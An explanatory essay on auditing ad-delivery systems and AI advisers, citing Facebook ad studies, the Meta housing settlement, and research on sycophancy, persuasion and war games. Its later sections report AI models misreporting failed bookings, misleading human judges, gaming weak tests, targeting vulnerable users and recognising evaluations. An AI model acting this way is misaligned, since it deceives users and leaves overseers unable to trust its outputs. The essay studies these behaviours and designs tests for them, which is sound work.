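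Suppose an employer bids $10 per click for a job ad aimed equally at men and women, and the model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Without a quality score, showing the ad to a man is worth $0.20 and showing it to a woman is worth $0.10. If the best rival ad is worth $0.15 for everyone, the employer wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. A quality score of $0.06 would raise the employer's values to $0.26 and $0.16, so both groups would see the ad.

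The same thing can happen when the predictions are equal. If 2% of each group would click, but the best rival ad is worth $0.15 for men and $0.25 for women because other advertisers value women more, again only men see the job ad.

A wrong prediction can also keep the system from collecting the data that would correct it. If women would click as often as men but the system shows the ad only to men, the ad's results can't reveal the mistake. The employer is unlikely to notice it either, because Meta usually places the bids itself within the advertiser's budget and, according to Imana and colleagues, doesn't report those bids, the predicted rates or the price of reaching each person.

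### One audience, different pictures

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to find out whom the system would show them to when the advertiser left that open. In each comparison, they targeted the same audience, ran the ads at the same time and changed one feature.

The researchers first tested the effect of budget by running the same ad with limits from $1 to $50 a day. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. We would expect this if other advertisers pay more to reach women, because an ad with a small budget loses more of the expensive auctions.

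With the budget fixed, the content made a much larger difference. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male, while a cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female. The researchers removed the text, headline and image, then restored them in different combinations, and found that the image mattered most. They also swapped the images on two ads that had been running for six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

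That suggested software was classifying the images, so Ali and colleagues made pictures that only software could detect. They took stereotypically masculine and feminine images and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. When they aimed these ads at all American users, the audience was about 60% male for the hidden masculine images and about 45% male for the hidden feminine ones. The visible versions produced nearly the same split. People can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so this is very good evidence that an automated prediction caused the difference.

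The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different images for each. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so they built an audience from North Carolina voter records, with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, which let them infer race from location. The audience reached by ads for lumber jobs was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black. All the ads competed for the same people at the same time, so competition from other advertisers can't explain the difference.

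The advertiser in these tests asked for clicks and accepted any adult in the audience. A learned incentive fits the results well, since a system that predicts clicks can get more of them by showing each ad to the people it predicts will click. But some of the skew could be error. An assessor could check by showing the lumber ad to equal numbers of randomly chosen men and women. If the women clicked as often as the men, the system would be losing clicks by showing the ad to fewer women.

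### The 2022 settlement

When the American housing department accused Facebook of discrimination in 2019, the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part. On 21 June 2022, the Justice Department filed a complaint over housing ads, together with a settlement in which Meta denied liability. The civil penalty was $115,054, the maximum that housing law then allowed, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms* (2022). More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a corrective system, now called the Variance Reduction System.

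For every housing ad, the system compares two breakdowns by sex and by estimated race. The first covers the people whom the ad could reach, weighted by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. The second covers the showings of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ × (|difference for group 1| + |difference for group 2| + …)

If the first breakdown is half men and half women, and 40% of the ad's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of the showings from women to men would remove the gap.

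The system closes gaps by multiplying bids. If the $10 ad in the earlier example had been for flats, a multiplier of 1.6 for women would make it worth $0.16 per showing, enough to beat the rival at $0.15. In practice the software adjusts bids without receiving each viewer's sex or race. It uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer to predict whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gap.

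The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met every target for May to August 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 showings:

| Requirement | Target share of ads | Achieved |
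|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

This was the fifth such report, and the last one listed in the department's case summary as updated in January 2025. Guidehouse also tested the calculation method on artificial data, but for the real ads it worked from totals that Meta supplied. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse runs no test ads of its own and receives no information about costs.

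### An outside test of the remedy

Imana and colleagues bought each test ad twice and declared one copy as housing, which switches on the corrective system. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, including golf, a hair product and two universities. They ran 36 pairs, with a one-day budget of $20 per ad, and aimed them at lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex.

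In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The corrected variance was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads, which may make those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they were. Variance by sex was mostly low even without the correction.

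With the correction, the average ad also reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed a little between them. Still, the fairer split seems to have reduced how many people an advertiser could reach on a fixed budget.

Any corrective system has an objective too, and this one could improve its score in ways nobody wants. It counts showings instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex. It could reduce a gap by lowering bids for the group that sees more of the ad, without helping the other group. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in for housing ads,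 the largest 19% had 79% of all showings. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. None of this is evidence that Meta has done so, but the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) announced plans to extend the system beyond housing, and Meta later applied it to job and credit ads, which the court's targets don't cover. When Imana and colleagues declared their hair product ad as housing, 43–44% of its showings went to Black users. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% with no correction. They tested only one ad on three audiences, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the voluntary version is weaker.

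### Campaigns with only a goal and a budget

These tests required the advertiser to fix the audience. Meta's Advantage+ now makes most of that choice, and Google's Performance Max does the same for ads in search results, YouTube and Gmail. In 2026 an Advantage+ advertiser can still stop the campaign, but can't refuse particular apps or inspect the predictions that determine who sees the ad.

Handing over the audience gives the system a new way to score well. Suppose a shop asks for as many sales as possible, and the system gets credit for every purchase by someone who saw the ad. It can choose between two groups of 1,000 people:

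| Group | Purchases without the ad | Purchases with the ad | Credited to the ad | Caused by the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 100 | 105 | 105 | 5 |
| Newcomers | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The system scores 105 by advertising to regular customers and 30 by advertising to newcomers, so it has an incentive to advertise to people who were going to buy anyway. The shop would see excellent results and might raise the advertising budget. This can happen without anyone intending it, because of how the score assigns credit.

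A shop that looks only at credited sales can't tell whether the ads led to 5 extra purchases or 105. To find out, it can withhold ads from a random part of the audience, or from a random set of towns if it can't choose individuals, and compare total sales with and without ads. If it relies on the platform to run the test, it should ask who chose the groups and which purchases counted.

### Scam ads: what managers chose

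Internal documents sometimes show which effects people chose. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Horwitz's report of 6 November 2025 on a cache of internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to one document, users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

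Managers made several of the decisions described in the documents. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud. In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could take no action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Executives set targets for cutting the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. These decisions reflect Meta's own aims, or at least its trade-offs, and retraining a model would not change them.

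According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system selects ads to match their interests. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone asked for this. It follows from the auction, where a click raises the estimated action rate for similar ads. A learned incentive therefore best explains who saw the scam ads, while the managers' rules explain much of why there were so many. Once staff had written the effect down, leaving it in place was also a decision, though the report doesn't show who made it or why.

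The two causes also interact. Meta made likely scammers who fell short of the 95% threshold pay more to win an auction, a policy it called "penalty bids". Suppose such an advertiser bids $4 per click, the best rival ad is worth $0.10, and the penalty halves the value of the bid. Showing the ad to someone with a predicted click rate of 3% is worth $0.12 before the penalty and $0.06 after it, so that person no longer sees the ad. Showing it to someone who has clicked on scams before, with a predicted rate of 6%, is still worth $0.12 after the penalty, so that person still sees it. With these numbers, the policy fails to protect the people most likely to fall for the scam.

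Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents presented "a selective view" and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He gave no corrected figure. He said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. According to Stone, tests run after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The drop in revenue matters because a policy meant to profit from scammers would be expected to increase it.

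A second Reuters report, from December 2025, describes something closer to an experiment. Meta calculated that banned ads made up 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024, but Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it. Whatever Meta's reason for disbanding the team, staffing and enforcement appear to have had a large effect on how many of these ads ran.

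### Models that learn to win customers

Ad systems increasingly write ads as well as place them, so the wording can also adapt to whatever works best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, as they competed for an audience on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates, and posting about news stories.

In the sales task, the model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on both and each chose one. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o checked the results for false or harmful content.

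These are some of the results for text feedback. A model that was no better than the original would win 50% of contests.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Kind of content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
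| News posts, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| News posts, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the original model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material, while the trained model called it "soft and flexible silicone", a claim that was not in the product description. El and Zou report that such behaviour appeared even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful.

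The evidence is uneven. The number of Qwen's news posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, which is hard to attribute to chance. The 14% relative increase in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches is only about three more pitches in 1,024, less than the variation across three checks of the original model, which ranged from 18 to 26. The abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

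El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So what a model learns to say depends on the audience that judges it, and a simulated audience may not reward the same things as real people.

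El and Zou did test one result on people. Participants read two product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The gain in persuasion carried over, but the test doesn't show that people would reward the false claims. Unlike simulated customers, real ones can return a watch whose case turns out to be plastic, and El and Zou note that they can also use outside knowledge to catch and punish false claims.

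The experiment also does not show why the false claims appeared. They may have helped pitches win, in which case the model learned an incentive to make them. But training on its own winning pitches might also have made the model less accurate in general, which would be plain error. Researchers can test this by removing the false claim from each pitch, leaving the rest unchanged, and running the contest again. If the corrected pitches lose more often than the originals did, the false claims were helping the originals win.

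### Ads inside chat assistants

An ad beside search results is separate from the results, but when a chat assistant that carries ads recommends a hotel, the sponsor could influence the advice itself, and the user sees only one answer. El and Zou expect a further step, in which a customer's AI assistant buys from a seller's AI model. The seller's model would then be learning to persuade software, and simulated customers would represent the market fairly accurately.

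An assessor can adapt the paired tests that worked on Facebook. She can ask an assistant to choose between two hotels hundreds of times, balancing the prices, reviews and order of presentation, and change only which hotel is the sponsor. If the assistant recommends hotel A in 60% of conversations when A pays and 45% when B pays, sponsorship has shifted the advice by 15 percentage points. The assessor can then raise the sponsor's price in steps to find out how much worse a deal the assistant will still recommend. She should also record what the assistant leaves out, since it could favour a sponsor without saying anything false by never mentioning the cheaper hotel.

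Such a shift might come from the company's instructions to the model, in which case the aim is the owner's. Removing the instructions and repeating the test would show whether it does. If the shift remains, it may have come from training, for example because the company selected versions of the assistant by revenue per conversation. That selection would also favor behavior that a test of two hotels can't detect, such as steering a conversation about a free weekend towards travel, where the ads are more expensive.

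To catch those, the company would have to run the two-copy test suggested for feeds, including ad revenue in only one copy's score and assigning users to the copies at random. Reviewers who don't know which copy wrote an answer could then rate the advice and record what each conversation ended up being about. Only the company can run this test, whereas an outsider with a subscription can run the hotel test.

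## How to test a language model that gives advice

The hotel test can show that a sponsor has shifted an assistant's advice, but training can also reward a language model for bad advice that nobody paid for. Developers train most chat assistants partly on human approval, which rewards answers for seeming right to the person judging them.

### What approval rewards

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a sample of the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If the judges always recognised a correct answer, this would simply train the model to be correct. But judges also approve some wrong answers, so

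approval rate = (share of answers that are right × share of right answers approved) + (share that are wrong × share of wrong answers approved)

In a hypothetical example, an adviser is right half the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If training makes it right 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If training instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 65% of them, approval rises to 72.5% with no change in accuracy. In this example, becoming more convincing raises approval about three times as much as becoming more accurate.

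Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people experienced in careful reading had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, with the passage available. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

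| Task and source of the training score | Judges' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that judges approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of careful judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, scored by a model of ordinary chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, scored on two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

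Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a student had time to write but failed harder ones.

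A learned incentive explains this well. Nobody asked for persuasive mistakes, and when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The result for programs is somewhat more artificial than the others, because the researchers designed the score to imitate hurried judges, though it agreed with the judges almost as well as they agreed with each other. The models were also small and are now old, so we can't infer much about a current assistant from the percentages. But many overseers work under similar time limits.

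The researchers also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deception that was trained in on purpose may therefore miss misleading behavior that ordinary training produces.

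### Two users in a hundred

The judges in that experiment were anonymous to the model. But a chat assistant often has a lot of information about the person who will rate its answer, and can learn to treat different people differently.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to change the user's mind about travelling.

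Another setting imitated therapy. Users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and at first all users rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users and still gave the others appropriate advice. According to Williams and colleagues, the model also learned to target the vulnerable users when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

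Such a model is hard to detect by random sampling. A random sample of 100 user profiles will include about two vulnerable users on average, and about 13% of the time will include none. This model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

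The simulated users followed the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can't measure how many real people reward harmful advice. It does show that a simple training method can find a small group who do. When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

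### Flattery outside the laboratory

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Nobody seems to have asked for the flattery when the company chose to train on the ratings, which makes this one of the clearer cases of a learned incentive in a widely used product.

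Measurements since then suggest that the problem is common, though their definitions differ. In *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark described in *PARROT* (2025), 11 models were given 10,404 queries and affirmed users far more than people did when giving advice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. Only 14.7% of cases involved a model switching from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed, so the larger figure includes many changes that did no such damage.

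Flattery can also change users' attitudes and behavior. *A Rational Analysis* describes experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants rated these models as better and less biased, which is a problem for any company that asks users whether its advice is fair. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites similar work in which people became surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. It also cites a study in which a sycophantic assistant made it harder for people to correct misconceptions in a technical task, and notes that agreement doesn't always increase trust, because the effect depends on the task and on how the model expresses agreement.

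*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had people work on 30 tasks with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. On tasks where the models agreed with and flattered users more, they also had larger effects on people's decisions. This correlation doesn't prove that flattery was the cause, since people may also be easier to influence on tasks that invite flattery.

### The same case with different hopes

An assessor can test for sycophancy without access to the model's training, by changing what the adviser knows about the user's wishes and nothing else:

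1. Collect cases that experts have already settled without time pressure, including plenty where the right answer is unwelcome.
2. Write three versions of each case. One doesn't mention the user's hopes, one adds that the user hopes for a yes, and one adds that the user hopes for a no.
3. Put every version to the adviser in a new conversation. Ask the neutral version twice, because a language model's answers can vary by chance.
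4. Count how many answers change between versions, and in which direction.

Tests for sycophancy work better when they vary what the user hopes rather than what the user believes. An analyst who writes "I think this building is a weapons store" may know something that isn't in the file, so an adviser could reasonably give her view some weight, but her hope that it is a weapons store isn't evidence. The user's job and background should also stay fixed. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that tests which give the model a whole user persona can confuse sycophancy with personalisation, such as explaining a diagnosis more simply to a patient than to a doctor.

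The wording of test prompts also matters. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. "I'm really hoping this one is confirmed" is therefore a tougher test than "Would confirmation be good news?"

Suppose an assessor has 100 files on buildings and asks whether the evidence in each is good enough to call the building a weapons store. The right answer is yes for 50 and no for the other 50. All the numbers here are invented:

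| What the adviser reads about the analyst | "Yes" when yes is right | "Yes" when no is right | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 |
| She hopes for a yes | 46 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 58 |
| She hopes for a no | 38 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 40 |

Twenty-four answers change between the two hopeful versions. In 21 of these files the answer follows the analyst's hope, and in 3 it goes against it, a net shift of 18 percentage points. When the assessor asks the neutral version twice, only 6 answers change, 3 in each direction. If the 24 changes were also due to chance, they should split about evenly, and 21 or more would follow the analyst's hope only about once in 7,000 attempts.

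The column of wrong approvals shows that an analyst who wants a yes gets 12 false identifications instead of 5. A test that measured only average accuracy could miss this increase if it used neutral wording. Real analysts under pressure to find targets may not use neutral wording.

Because of what Williams and colleagues found, the assessor should repeat the test with users who seem lonely, insecure or dependent on the adviser, and report the results for these users separately. She should also compare what the answers leave out. An adviser might give the same verdict in both versions but omit the two strongest objections from the one for a hopeful analyst.

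If the answers follow the user's hopes, the company may have instructed the model to be supportive, which the assessor can check as in the hotel test. If the answers still shift without that instruction, the developer can run the same files through a copy of the model saved before it was trained on approval. A smaller shift in the earlier copy would point to an incentive learned in that training, while an equal shift would suggest that the model picked up the habit from the text it was first trained on.

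### War games

Besides sycophancy, people in a military headquarters may worry that a model leans towards force regardless of what its user wants. Kenneth Payne of King's College London cites two studies from 2024 that raised this concern. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

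In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The game described their 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, in words and didn't number them.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

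These results could come from a stable disposition or from the way Payne set up the game. GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against rivals, it won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because he built the deadlines into particular crises instead of adding them to identical ones.

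The rules also produced some of the most alarming outcomes. In a small share of turns, the game simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more escalatory action. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because this rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, which it did once.

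The absence of concessions is harder to interpret. Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also be part of the reason, because every game ended with a winner, so a player about to lose at the deadline had nothing further to lose by escalating. A model that was only trying to win would behave in much the same way, and the experimenter gave it that aim.

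Claude's behavior looks more like a disposition. It repeatedly threatened strategic nuclear attack, with or without a deadline, and never went on to all-out war. But each model had only 14 chances to escalate to all-out war, counting both sides when it played itself, and 0 times in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

An experimenter could test whether a model's tendency comes from its own disposition or from the rules of the exercise. She would replay one crisis many times and change a single feature each time, such as the deadline, the description of the leader's personality, or whether a negotiated settlement counts as success. If the tendency survived all these changes, that would be good evidence of a disposition. If it disappeared when a settlement counted as success, the rules would be the better explanation.

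Payne's models also made the decisions themselves. To test something closer to decision support, researchers could ask the model to recommend an action to a commander who hopes to avoid a war, and then to one who hopes for a decisive strike. If the recommendations differed, the model would be giving the aggressive commander a more polished version of his own view.

### Open and covert persuasion

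Even a clearly slanted adviser matters only to the extent that it influences the person it advises. The evidence on how much influence advisers have seems contradictory at first.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The models were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while talking to professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

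The advantage seems to come mostly from making more claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Persuasion correlated more closely with the total number of claims than with the number of accurate ones, and people were poor at telling which persuaders were making things up. An overseer reading a long, fluent justification for a recommendation could easily have the same difficulty.

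Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of the chatbot. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

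The covert version moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate isn't distinguishable from zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a broader index of three questions, covert persuasion produced a small but detectable change of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

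Much of the difference comes from how little persuasion people in the covert version received. Four in ten of them never came across the argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about economics. Lack of exposure doesn't explain all of the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert remarks about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version.

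Timing also makes the gap look larger, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A 21-point shift might also have shrunk a great deal over that time.

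The two studies are consistent if a long, focused conversation can persuade people strongly for a while and passing remarks hardly persuade them at all. That is reassuring about covert political influence through general-purpose chatbots, particularly because people with the covert version were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

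This is less reassuring for decision support. A doctor who asks a system about a patient, or an analyst who asks about a target, has already raised the subject, so the system doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. They also usually decide soon after getting the advice, before its effect can fade. Neither study tested such professional judgements. The closest evidence is from Wen and colleagues, whose judges had the relevant passage in front of them and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. In both persuasion studies, the researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results show what an owner could achieve and don't suggest that the models had that aim themselves.

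### When a model suspects a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use, which is becoming harder to take for granted. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which discusses Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded from Mythos 5.2's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how the choices changed or by how much.

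Test awareness could bias the results in either direction. An adviser that picks up signs of a test might flatter the user less than it would in ordinary use, so the test of hopes would underestimate the problem. A model that recognises a war game as a game might launch missiles it would never recommend to a real commander, and Payne's results would then overstate the danger. A high rate of awareness doesn't show which error is occurring, and it isn't evidence that the model is hiding anything.

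An assessor can reduce the problem by using real requests. With permission, she could take past questions from analysts or patients, remove the identifying details, and add the sentence about the user's hopes to a random half. She could then compare the shift in the advice with the shift in her invented cases. If the adviser follows users' hopes in 18% of real requests and 5% of invented ones, the invented cases are probably too easy to recognise or too unlike the real work, and she should rely on the larger number.

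## How to check whether the overseer can see, judge and intervene

Slanted advice does less harm if someone can recognise a bad recommendation and stop it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that this person's oversight is effective only if she meets four conditions. She must have a way to prevent the harm (causal power), know that action is needed and what would work (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions).

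All four are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different supervision. An assessor can make the conditions more precise by starting with one particular harm, such as the wrongful refusal of a disability benefit, and putting these questions to the organisation:

| Condition | Question for the organisation | Sign that the condition has failed |
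|---|---|---|
| Causal power | What happens to a case after the reviewer rejects the recommendation? | The recommendation takes effect anyway, or managers routinely reverse the rejection |
| Epistemic access | What evidence can the reviewer see that the system didn't select or summarise? | Reviewers can't open the original records, or almost never do |
| Self-control | How many cases does one person review in a shift, and how long does a proper check take? | The checks would take more hours than the shift has, or approvals get faster as the shift goes on |
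| Fitting intentions | What does the organisation measure and reward in its reviewers? | Targets count the cases closed, and nobody counts the errors caught |

The assessor should check separately whether each overseer can see, judge and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who check single outputs as they appear, people who watch for patterns over weeks and can have the system retrained, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. A radiologist may be able to correct one report but have no way to see that the software has become less accurate since last year. The paper also applies its framework to a hiring system and finds a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

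### Power to change the outcome

An overseer has causal power if she can affect the system or the consequences of its output enough to reduce the risk. For an admissions tool, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the software's provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options" that only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a broken stop button or an objection that everyone ignores by default. An option available for only a split second is little better, because she may not be able to act in time.

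The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve false assumptions about oversight, including that overseers have the authority to decide and a workable way to override the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change someone's group, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Where changes were banned, advisers could only sign off on the algorithm's result.

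Expert advisers can be equally powerless. In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

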